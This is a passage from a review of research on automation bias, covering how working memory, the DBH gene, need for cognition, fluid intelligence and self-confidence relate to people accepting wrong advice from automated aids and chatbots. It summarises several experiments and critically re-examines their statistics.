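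Supervising several aircraft is more varied than a vigilance test, and personality seems to matter less there. In one two-hour simulation, 131 undergraduates supervised four unmanned aircraft while an automated system recommended how to classify images and whether to authorise weapon strikes. Its recommendations were right 60% of the time for some participants and 86.7% for others. The Big Five personality traits did not predict accuracy or how often people accepted the recommendations beyond what chance would produce. They also did not predict how many images people left unprocessed.

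How participants felt during the task was more informative. In the second hour, ratings of distress, worry and engagement together explained an extra 10–12% of the variance in accuracy on the image task and in how many images people neglected on both tasks. People who were more distressed neglected more images. But they gave these ratings after the session, so poor performance may have caused the distress. The ratings also did not predict how often people accepted the automation's recommendations, which is a closer measure of automation bias.

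Acceptance of the weapon-strike recommendations fell over the two hours, even among people whose automation was right 86.7% of the time. As they tired, these participants seem to have found it easier to ignore the automation than to rely on it, so people who stop paying attention do not necessarily accept more advice.

### The DBH gene

Working memory is partly heritable, so some researchers have looked for a genetic basis for automation bias. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied DBH, a gene for an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemicals affect the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in working memory. The researchers expected people to cope better with a faulty aid if their variants produced less of the enzyme and so left relatively more dopamine.

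Researchers genotyped 795 people and selected 50 with the combination of variants linked to the lowest enzyme activity and 50 with the combination linked to the highest. Participants had ten seconds to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. They did 50 trials without an aid, 50 with an aid that was always right, and 200 with one that was right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances each recommendation was based on.

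| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy when the 80% aid was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy when the 80% aid was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The groups differed substantially only when the advice was wrong. The 11-point gap amounts to four or five of each person's 40 wrong-advice trials. The low-activity group was no less accurate when the aid was right, so it was better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more inclined to reject advice.

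The low-activity group also checked the distances more than twice as often as others when the advice was wrong, but no more often when it was right. If people could find errors only by checking, they would not know which advice to check, so this group must have noticed from the map that something looked wrong and then clicked to confirm it. Their advantage would then lie in spotting suspicious advice rather than in a general habit of checking.

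The size of the effect is open to doubt. Comparing two extreme groups exaggerates how much a gene explains in the population, because it leaves out people with intermediate combinations. The published statistics are also inconsistent. The direct test on wrong-advice trials implies that genotype explained 12% of the variance in accuracy, while the group averages and the other tests together imply about a third. Even 12% would be a lot for one gene. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that meta-analyses had found only weak and inconsistent links between working memory and COMT, another gene that affects dopamine.

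The researchers had no working memory scores for the 100 participants, so they could not test their preferred explanation. They called for replication in larger samples before anyone drew firm conclusions or used the results to select staff. No replication appears to have followed, and one experiment with 50 people per group is not enough evidence to treat DBH as a predictor of automation bias.

### Better checking or more spare time?

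If people with high working memory capacity catch more failures, they may be better at checking the automation, or they may find the manual tasks easier and so have more time left to check it. An employer would want to know which, since reducing the manual work would help a low-capacity operator who is short of time, but not one who wouldn't check anyway.

Much of the evidence fits the second explanation. In the 1993 experiments, people monitored well when they had no manual tasks to do. Attentional control also predicts how well people handle several tasks at once when the study is not about supervising an automated aid. Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, with samples of 474 and 321 young adults doing simulated work. Saqer's (2015) dissertation on automation and unmanned vehicles, *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory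 Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, unexpectedly found that short-term memory predicted performance on the primary task. All of these results could hold even if more able people were no more suspicious of automation.

Spare time cannot be the whole explanation, though. Brady and colleagues found that working memory predicted performance on monitoring tasks (.31) about as well as it predicted multitasking (.27), even though a standard vigilance test has no competing manual work. In the DBH experiment, the two groups performed about equally without an aid but differed when the aid was wrong. If replicated, that result would be good evidence that the groups differ in checking itself.

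People also have to recognise a failure when they look at it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, tested how well people could judge whether two aircraft were on course to conflict, then had them supervise automation that made this judgement for them in simulated air traffic control. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed. Because this was skill in the automated task itself, it would help even someone with plenty of time. It still left a substantial share of the differences between people unexplained.

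Current evidence clearly shows that working memory capacity helps people handle the overall workload, but its effect on checking the automation is uncertain. A better experiment would adjust the manual tasks to be equally demanding for each participant and use eye tracking to record how often people looked at the automated display. If people with high capacity still looked more often or caught more failures, spare time could not explain the difference.

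### When the automation almost never fails

Most of these experiments use automation that fails far more often than anyone would tolerate in an aircraft. Leidheiser's aid was wrong on one trial in five. Even the most accurate display in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues was wrong 5% of the time, although detection stayed much the same across the three levels of accuracy. Frequent failures keep the experiments short enough to run. If the automation failed once in 1,000 trials, each participant would need 16,000 trials to encounter 16 failures, which would take about 44 hours at ten seconds per trial.

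The advantage of high capacity may shrink when failures are rare. With near-perfect automation, nearly every failure is a first failure, and Jipp found only a small advantage at first failures. In the DBH experiment, both groups almost never checked the distances while the aid was always right. They may have glanced at the map and seen nothing suspicious, or they may have stopped looking. Because the aid gave no wrong advice during that block, the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

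In *Cognitive abilities and trust calibration* (2027), Ku, McLaughlin and colleagues had 111 people use a memory aid that was perfect at first, then right 65% of the time, then perfect again. When the aid began to fail, trust fell by about the same amount at every level of ability. Once the aid was accurate again, trust recovered more in people with greater working memory capacity. The study measured trust rather than detection, but it is another case in which ability made little difference at the first failures.

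Any remaining advantage would be hard to see in ordinary work. The two DBH groups were equally accurate when the aid was right, and the decision aid tested by Textor and colleagues compensated for limited working memory when its advice was right. A supervisor could watch two operators use correctly working automation for months and see no difference between them, even if one was much more likely to miss the next failure.

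## Experiments with planted wrong answers

People who ask a chatbot a question are not usually doing another demanding task at the same time, as pilots are. The answer is in plain view, so catching a mistake depends more on thinking it through than on looking in the right place. Experimenters test this by giving people wrong advice on some trials, and much of their research is about whether people who enjoy thinking, or are good at it, accept fewer wrong answers.

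### Making people think before they accept advice

An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, is an early source for the claim that need for cognition matters. Questionnaires measure this trait by asking people how well certain statements describe them. The version used in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking is not my idea of fun".

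Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that was similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues call these steps cognitive forcing functions, because they are meant to make people think before they accept the advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those with a forcing function and 49% for those with no AI.

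The researchers then split participants at the median score on a four-item need-for-cognition scale and concluded that forcing functions helped the high scorers more. Among high scorers, acceptance of the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%, which was statistically significant. Among low scorers it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. This difference in significance does not show that forcing functions helped one group more. The two falls differed by 7 percentage points, and judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Both groups also became significantly better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers.

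In the meal experiment, people who scored high in need for cognition accepted wrong advice more often than low scorers, both with a forcing function (57% against 37%) and without one (77% against 50%). Yet Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, cite research on cognitive forcing among the evidence that such people overrely less on wrong advice.

However, low scorers were not better at catching errors. Without a forcing function, they picked the right ingredient on 9% of wrong-advice trials, against 8% for high scorers. When they didn't follow the AI's wrong advice, they mostly chose a different wrong ingredient, which they did on 38% of those wrong-advice trials, against 16% for high scorers.

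The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often each group picked the right ingredient when the AI had identified it correctly, and therefore of discrimination:

| | Right advice followed (estimate) | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, advice shown immediately | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High scorers, with a forcing function | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
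| Low scorers, advice shown immediately | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low scorers, with a forcing function | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

When the advice appeared immediately, the two groups were about equally poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but high scorers gave the AI's answer more often, like Reviewer A in the payment-fraud example. Forcing functions seem to have improved discrimination more among high scorers (by 16 points) than among low scorers (by 6), which supports the original conclusion better than the acceptance figures do. High scorers also trusted the AI less when they had to think first, while low scorers' trust did not change. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

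*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers some support from other tasks. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants high in need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations. They may not have been harder to mislead, though, because explanations can also help by persuading people to accept good advice.

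### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a much larger test in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with 1,372 people across three main experiments and a small additional sample. They used seven problems from research on cognitive reflection, reworded because many people have seen the originals. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

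Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

Afterwards, participants completed a five-item need-for-cognition scale, a three-item scale of trust in AI, and a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning rather than from knowledge. The test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit. A typical problem in such tests is to find the next number in the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, which is 18 because the steps grow by one each time. Shaw and Nave did not measure cognitive reflection as a separate trait, because the task itself consisted of cognitive reflection problems.

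Study 1 compared 238 people who had access to the chatbot with 121 who did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people without access (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the answers the chatbot gave them were wrong.

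The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the problems right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have reached it alone. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. When the chatbot was available and wrong, participants got 31.5% right, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. They consulted it on only about half of those problems, so the drop was probably about twice as large when they did.

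### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

Shaw and Nave report the effect of each trait as an odds ratio per standard deviation increase in the trait score, so a ratio below 1 means that people with higher scores showed the measured behavior less often.

| Outcome | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the chatbot (Study 1) | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 (not significant) |
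| Following a wrong answer once consulted (Study 1) | 3.47 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Following any answer once consulted (Study 2) | 2.51 | 0.84 (not significant) | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Following a wrong answer rather than correcting it (all studies) | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

In Study 1, trust in AI and fluid intelligence were both strongly associated with following wrong answers. If someone had an 80% chance of following a wrong answer (odds of 4), an otherwise similar person who trusted AI one standard deviation more would have a 93% chance (odds multiplied by 3.47). Someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would have a 48% chance (odds multiplied by 0.23).

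Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, had a different pattern in Study 1. High scorers consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate on wrong-advice trials (odds ratio 1.86), but once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow a wrong answer. Taken at face value, this means they were protected mainly by consulting it less, but the 95% confidence interval for following a wrong answer (0.36 to 1.51) allows for anything from a strong protective effect to a moderate harmful one.

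In Study 1, Shaw and Nave also used a questionnaire to measure need for cognitive closure, the preference for a definite answer over uncertainty. Participants who scored higher were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11), but the effect was only just significant (*p* = .036) and they did not measure the trait again.

In Study 2, 485 people solved the problems, and about half of them had a 30-second limit per problem. Neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot. This is hard to compare with the earlier, strong result for fluid intelligence because the two analyses measure different things. The Study 2 model covers every trial on which people consulted the chatbot and appears to combine right answers with wrong ones, so it predicts the overall acceptance rate. A trait that led people to follow more right answers and fewer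 wrong ones could leave that rate unchanged. Trust in AI did predict the rate, as a general willingness to accept advice should.

The best estimates come from the pooled analysis of all the studies. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed the answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave compared the first two outcomes. In this larger sample, need for cognition did predict who followed the wrong answer, with an odds ratio of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.64). For a person with average odds, an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition would lower the chance of following rather than correcting a wrong answer from about 79% to 63%. The same increase in fluid intelligence would lower it to 58%, and the same increase in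 trust would raise it to 94%.

Need for cognition looks much less important in a second pooled analysis, which includes problems on which people did not consult the chatbot. Overall, the odds of a right answer were 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio was about 13 for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition (odds ratio 0.83, *p* = .032) and about 11 for people one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. People who enjoyed thinking were somewhat less affected by the chatbot, but their accuracy still depended heavily on whether it was right.

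### Scores collected after the task

Shaw and Nave's participants did the problems before the other measures, so their trust ratings may reflect how the session went, as with the questionnaires in Skitka's and Warren and colleagues' experiments. Their need-for-cognition scores could be affected too, since someone who has just copied several answers may be less inclined to claim a love of complex problems. A timed reasoning test is less open to this kind of reinterpretation, but effort could still affect both the test and the task. A participant in a hurry to finish would tend both to accept the chatbot's answers and to do badly on the test.

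Pitts and colleagues had students solve programming problems with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Students' general trust in AI for programming, measured beforehand, was not significantly related to how often they followed wrong suggestions, but their trust in that assistant, measured afterwards, was significantly related (a correlation of .441, or 19% of the variance). The two questionnaires asked about different things, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a reason to doubt that Shaw and Nave's odds ratios for trust would be as large if participants had answered the questions a week earlier.

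### Doubting the chatbot or solving the problem

A person who can solve a problem unaided will usually notice when the chatbot gets it wrong, even if they are no more suspicious of AI than other people. Suppose two people try each problem themselves and take the chatbot's answer only when they can't solve it. One can solve 80% of the problems and the other 30%. The first will accept 20% of the wrong answers and the second 70%, an odds ratio of more than 9, although both follow the same rule.

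Fluid intelligence is the trait most open to this objection, because the test and the task both consist of short reasoning problems. The comparison between following and correcting adds to the problem because it counts a rejection only if the person then gave the right answer, which excludes people who rightly distrusted the chatbot but could not do the arithmetic. In Studies 2 and 3, each participant also solved one problem without the chatbot, but one problem is far too few to measure a person's ability.

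The same difficulty would arise if researchers used cognitive reflection scores as a predictor. Solving the test's bat-and-ball problem requires both a willingness to question the first answer that comes to mind and enough arithmetic to find the right one. A high score could predict resistance to wrong advice for either reason.

Why someone catches errors matters to an employer, because a person who catches them by knowing the answer will do so only in tasks they are good at. Someone good at number puzzles may still miss a wrong drug dose. Griffiths and colleagues tested one such task-specific skill, detecting aircraft conflicts. A general disposition to check would be more useful to screen for, because it should carry over from one task to another.

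Study 3 shows that checking is hard to separate from problem-solving, even when behaviour changes a lot. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. Some earned $0.20 and a place in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. The others received no payment for accuracy and no feedback.

| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
|---|---|---|
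| Right answers followed once consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers overridden once consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Discrimination | 8 points | 35 points |
| Accuracy on the problem without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the payment and feedback, people overrode wrong answers more than twice as often. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Accuracy also rose by 22 points on the problem they solved without the chatbot, so part of the change must have come from trying harder or learning from the feedback. Shaw and Nave always combined the payment with the feedback, so it is unknown which mattered more. Even with both, people followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Still, how often someone catches an error depends on the circumstances as well as on their traits.

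### Consulting, accepting and catching errors

Studies disagree about need for cognition partly because they measure different outcomes. A person first decides whether to consult an AI, then whether to accept its answer. A third outcome is catching errors, which requires accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A trait could influence any one of these without influencing the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether people high in need for cognition consult the chatbot less. They did in Shaw and Nave's Study 1. In Study 2 the relationship ran in the same direction but was not significant (*p* = .101). Shaw and Nave also compared people who used the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never, and reported a highly significant difference in need for cognition. That test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 participants, so it seems to have counted each trial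 as a separate person. A rough correction for the six chatbot trials per person reduces the *t* statistic from 6.2 to about 2.5, which is much weaker evidence.

Yu and colleagues gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with the option of asking a chatbot. Participants used it on 47% of tasks. Need for cognition did not predict who used it (*p* = .50), while a favourable attitude to AI did (*p* < .001). Perhaps enjoyment of thinking makes little difference when a task requires so little thought, although there was no significant effect with harder versions of the tasks either. In a separate sample, people low in need for cognition expected help to save them more time. That is a plausible reason to consult an AI more, but it evidently was not enough to change behaviour here. Yu and colleagues planted no errors, so their results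 do not show who would have accepted one.

Avoiding the chatbot is also a poor substitute for judging when it is right. In Study 2, people with no time limit who used it at most once got 51.5% of the problems right, and it made little difference whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Regular users got 80.0% right when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The chatbot was right about half the time, so regular users also averaged close to 50%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same users would average 74%, while people who avoided it would still get only about half right.

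In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers had told the AI to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. On the last question the AI always disagreed with the student, and it persuaded 79% of them. It was at least as persuasive with false answers (82%) as with true ones (76%). Among students who had already learned that it was wrong on all four earlier questions, it still persuaded 61%.

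Jones and colleagues report that people high in need for cognition resisted persuasion best. In one way this is better evidence of a disposition than Shaw and Nave's, because the students gave their own answers first, so a switch clearly reflects the AI's influence. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, so it's unlikely that many resisted because they already knew the answer. But resisting persuasion is not the same as catching errors. The AI argued for the true answer on about half of those last questions, and students who kept their own answers on these were relying on the AI too little. The students also completed the questionnaires after the conversations, so the doubt about the order of measurement applies here too.

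Pitts and colleagues avoided that doubt by measuring need for cognition before the task. They gave 50 students on computing-related courses 14 Python problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Eight suggestions were right and six contained planted errors, such as a faulty loop condition or a missing bracket. Students higher in need for cognition made more correct decisions about whether to follow a suggestion (a correlation of .371, or 14% of the variance), at least partly because they rejected fewer right suggestions (−.312, or 10% of the variance). They were not significantly less likely to follow wrong ones.

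This is nearly the reverse of the usual account, which predicts that enjoying thinking protects people from bad advice. It resembles the meal experiment, where high scorers stood out by making more use of right advice. But the scale Pitts and colleagues used asked specifically about programming, for example whether students liked understanding how code works, so it may partly measure interest or skill in the subject. Programming knowledge had almost the same correlation with correct decisions (.370). With only 50 students, a correlation must exceed about .28 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between need for cognition and accepting wrong suggestions.

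## Experiments on self-confidence and perceived expertise

Whether people use an aid depends partly on the alternative, which is usually doing the work themselves. Someone with little faith in an aid may still rely on it heavily if they have even less faith in their own ability. In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed the rule that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in controlling the system by hand.

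### Trust minus self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral dissertation that Moray supervised, reported four experiments on this idea. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. They chose between automatic and manual control, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant. Operators heated simulated orange juice by adjusting two pumps and a heater, and tried to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it.

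In Lee's first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. In the second, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These figures are far larger than any for the complacency questionnaires, but they are not comparable, because much of the variation was within operators over time. As Gao and Lee point out, the model also included each operator's earlier use of automatic control, and habit alone can predict a good deal. The biases are the part of the model that concerns individual differences, and in the third experiment they corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

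Gao and Lee wrote the rule as a difference:

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator using automation keeps using it until the difference falls below a negative threshold, and an operator working by hand continues until it rises above a positive one. Trust also changes gradually. With the settings they chose, trust moves halfway from its current level to the automation's apparent capability at each step, and the threshold is 0.27.

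Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 and the automation's capability suddenly drops to 0.2. Ignoring random variation, trust falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.6 takes over at the third step, when trust minus self-confidence reaches −0.325. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.4 never takes over, because trust cannot fall below 0.2 and the difference cannot fall below −0.2. If that operator's self-confidence is accurate, manual control would have been twice as good as the automation.

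Low self-confidence can also perpetuate itself. Operators in the plant could always see how well the automation worked, but they had to switch it off to see how well they worked by hand. In Gao and Lee's simulations, a low initial belief in one's own skill therefore changed reliance a lot, while a low initial belief in the automation changed it little.

Gao and Lee's model explained 74–79% of the variance in how 24 people used automatic control, although they chose some of its settings to fit the same data. They treat self-confidence as a state that changes from moment to moment and self-efficacy as an enduring trait. Someone's confidence in running a pasteurisation plant may predict little about how they will use an aid for another job.

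### Answering before and after seeing the advice

Many later experiments replace the plant with a series of questions. Participants answer each question before and after seeing the aid's advice, and they rate their confidence in their first answer. The trust-minus-self-confidence rule predicts that people will switch to the advised answer when they are unsure of their own and keep their own when they are sure.

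This is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy. When a question has two possible answers and a person and the aid disagree, one of them must be right. If their errors are unrelated, the one who is more accurate on that kind of question is more likely to be right. People who know their own accuracy should therefore switch to the aid's answer when the aid is more accurate than they are.

Suppose Carla and Dan each answer 100 two-choice questions. Both get 90% of the 50 easy questions right and 60% of the 50 hard ones. The aid is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Carla is well calibrated, so she is 90% sure of her easy answers and 60% sure of her hard ones. Dan is 95% sure of his easy answers and 85% sure of his hard ones. Both know how accurate the aid is, and switch to its answer whenever they disagree with it and are less than 80% sure of their own.

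| | Carla (calibrated) | Dan (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 75 | 75 |
| Switches to right advice | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 85 | 75 |

Dan is an extreme version of Reviewer B in the payment-fraud example. He never gives up a right answer for wrong advice, but he gets no benefit from the aid. Carla accepts some wrong advice but finishes with more right answers than Dan or the aid alone. Someone with the same skill who was never more than 70% sure would switch every time and get 80 right, the same as the aid.

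When Carla and the aid disagree, she accepts 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice, so her discrimination score is 40 percentage points. Dan rejects all the advice and the underconfident person accepts all of it, so both score zero. Carla does better because her confidence is higher on the questions she is good at. A person's average confidence affects how much advice they accept, but only confidence that varies with their accuracy from question to question helps them choose which advice to accept.

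### People who overestimate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an AI. They gave 249 online participants difficult four-option logical reasoning questions. Participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice and answered again. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. Participants then estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers compared these estimates with the true scores.

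| First six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves switched to the advice less often and accepted much less of the correct advice, as the trust-minus-self-confidence rule predicts. Their reluctance did not protect them from wrong advice, since they kept fewer of their own correct answers than people with accurate estimates did, though this difference was not significant.

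The last row of the table may be misleading. Taken literally, it means that overestimators gave up 73% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, yet they switched in only 32% of disagreements overall. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the six questions, so many participants would have had only one right answer to give up, or none. If people with none were counted as zero, the row's values would be too low, especially for overestimators, who probably had fewer right answers initially.

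A larger problem is that the measure of overestimation depends on reliance. Suppose two people both expect to get four out of six answers right. One accepts the AI's correct advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two. Only the second counts as an overestimator, although both were equally confident. Rejecting good advice may therefore have caused the measured overestimation, rather than resulted from it. A better test would measure overestimation on a separate set of questions answered without advice.

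### Attempts to calibrate self-confidence

He and colleagues also tried to correct people's self-assessments. Some participants received a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among people who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial.

Overestimators' accuracy on six new questions then rose from 46% to 51%, which was not a significant change. Underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have shown underestimators how good they were, giving them an illusion of superiority over the AI.

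Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for much of this. People who score unusually well by luck tend to underestimate their score, and people who score unusually badly by luck tend to overestimate it. Both groups should move towards the average next time, with or without a tutorial. The average across both sets of questions was 57%, and both groups moved towards it. He et al. had assigned the tutorial at random, which allows a fairer comparison. On the second set of questions, people who had received the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance from people who had not.

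They also report that improved self-assessment accounted for 59.3% of overestimators' gain in accuracy, a figure derived from a correlation of −.77. Much of this correlation is automatic because they calculated self-assessment as the estimated score minus the true score. This difference falls whenever the true score rises and the estimate stays the same.

People can misjudge the aid as well as themselves. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment on teaching people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses, participants tended to underestimate the AI but were optimistic about how well they would do with its help. The paper suggests that underrating an AI and overrating oneself can both lead people to neglect the AI. It also reports that participants became clearly less confident when the AI disagreed with their first answer. Confidence ratings collected after the advice can therefore be affected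 by it, a weakness they share with trust questionnaires collected after a task.

Ma and colleagues studied calibration more directly in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). They compared several ways of aligning people's confidence with their accuracy, and reported that calibration improved joint performance with an AI and made reliance more rational in some respects. We would expect this kind of benefit from Carla's example. However, the study tested interventions, so it does not show that people who are naturally well calibrated resist wrong advice better.

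### Perceived expertise and an AI that sometimes abstains

Perceived expertise is how much people think they know about a subject, as distinct from demonstrated expertise, such as that of a trained radiologist. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. From a trust questionnaire alone, a researcher would have wrongly expected them to rely on it more. The difference between their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence could explain the result.

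Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured both perceived expertise and accuracy. They asked 455 people how well they could handle financial decisions and treated the top 30% as perceived experts. Participants then made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings, each with two good options and two or three poor ones. For each decision, they answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's response and answered again. They never learned whether their answers were right.

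The AI advised some participants on every decision, but for others it abstained on two decisions in the middle and displayed the message "No advice available." Those participants had read that the AI would give advice only when its advice was likely to be valuable, although the researchers chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option to everyone, always different from the one the participant had chosen.

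| Last two decisions | Perceived experts, AI always advised | Perceived experts, AI had abstained | Others, AI always advised | Others, AI had abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in first answer (0–100) | 70 | 69 | 47 | 47 |
| First answer right | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Final answer right | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

Perceived experts were over 20 points more confident than the others but only about 8 percentage points more accurate. When the AI always gave advice, they started slightly ahead in accuracy but finished 12 points behind because they rejected so much good advice. If the ratings are read as percentages, the perceived experts' confidence seems to have roughly matched their accuracy, while the others were underconfident. The perceived experts' mistake may have been to underrate the AI, which was always right.

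Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more advice if the AI had previously abstained, while the others accepted slightly less. The difference between the two effects was significant, but the decrease among the others was not significant on its own. The pattern disappeared when participants' accuracy on earlier decisions replaced perceived expertise in the analysis, so it seems to depend more on what people believed about their ability than on the ability itself.

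The AI's abstention mainly prevented a decline in acceptance of its advice. Among perceived experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance before any abstention was similar in the two conditions (56.7% and 60.6%). It later fell to 41.4% when the AI always gave advice and rose slightly, to 67.2%, when the AI had abstained. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires perceived experts because they have to keep weighing it against their own judgment. These participants reported less mental burden when the AI had abstained (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' analysis, reduced burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. The AI that always advised also disagreed with people about three times as often in the first six decisions, because it sometimes recommended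 the other good option to people who had already chosen well. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, but they had only 55 perceived experts in that condition.

A stock-picking study gives a weaker hint in the same direction. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated their own expertise lower seemed easier for the AI to sway. Because several rankings were defensible, the study measured the AI's influence but could not show whether people who changed their rankings were making a mistake.

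### Self-confidence and discrimination

The best-known recent finding on self-confidence and AI comes from a survey rather than an experiment. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. This resembles the trust-minus-self-confidence rule, except that the outcome is checking the AI's work rather than taking manual control.

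All of these measures are self-reports, so confident workers may simply have described their thinking favourably. The survey also did not test whether workers who reported more critical thinking caught more of the AI's errors.

The experiments support the claim that self-confidence lowers the acceptance rate, but it is much less certain that self-confidence improves discrimination. The AI in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment never gave wrong advice, so perceived experts could not show that they would reject it. Abstention raised their acceptance more when their first answer was wrong, and the advice could help, than when it was already right. But neither increase was significant at the 5% level, so the difference between them is weak evidence of better judgment.

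The experiment by He et al. included wrong advice. Participants who underestimated their own scores switched answers about as often as those who estimated accurately, but they kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong. This may mean that modest people are generally better judges of advice. It may also result from the scoring, since anyone who handled the advice well got a higher score and was therefore more likely to have underestimated it.

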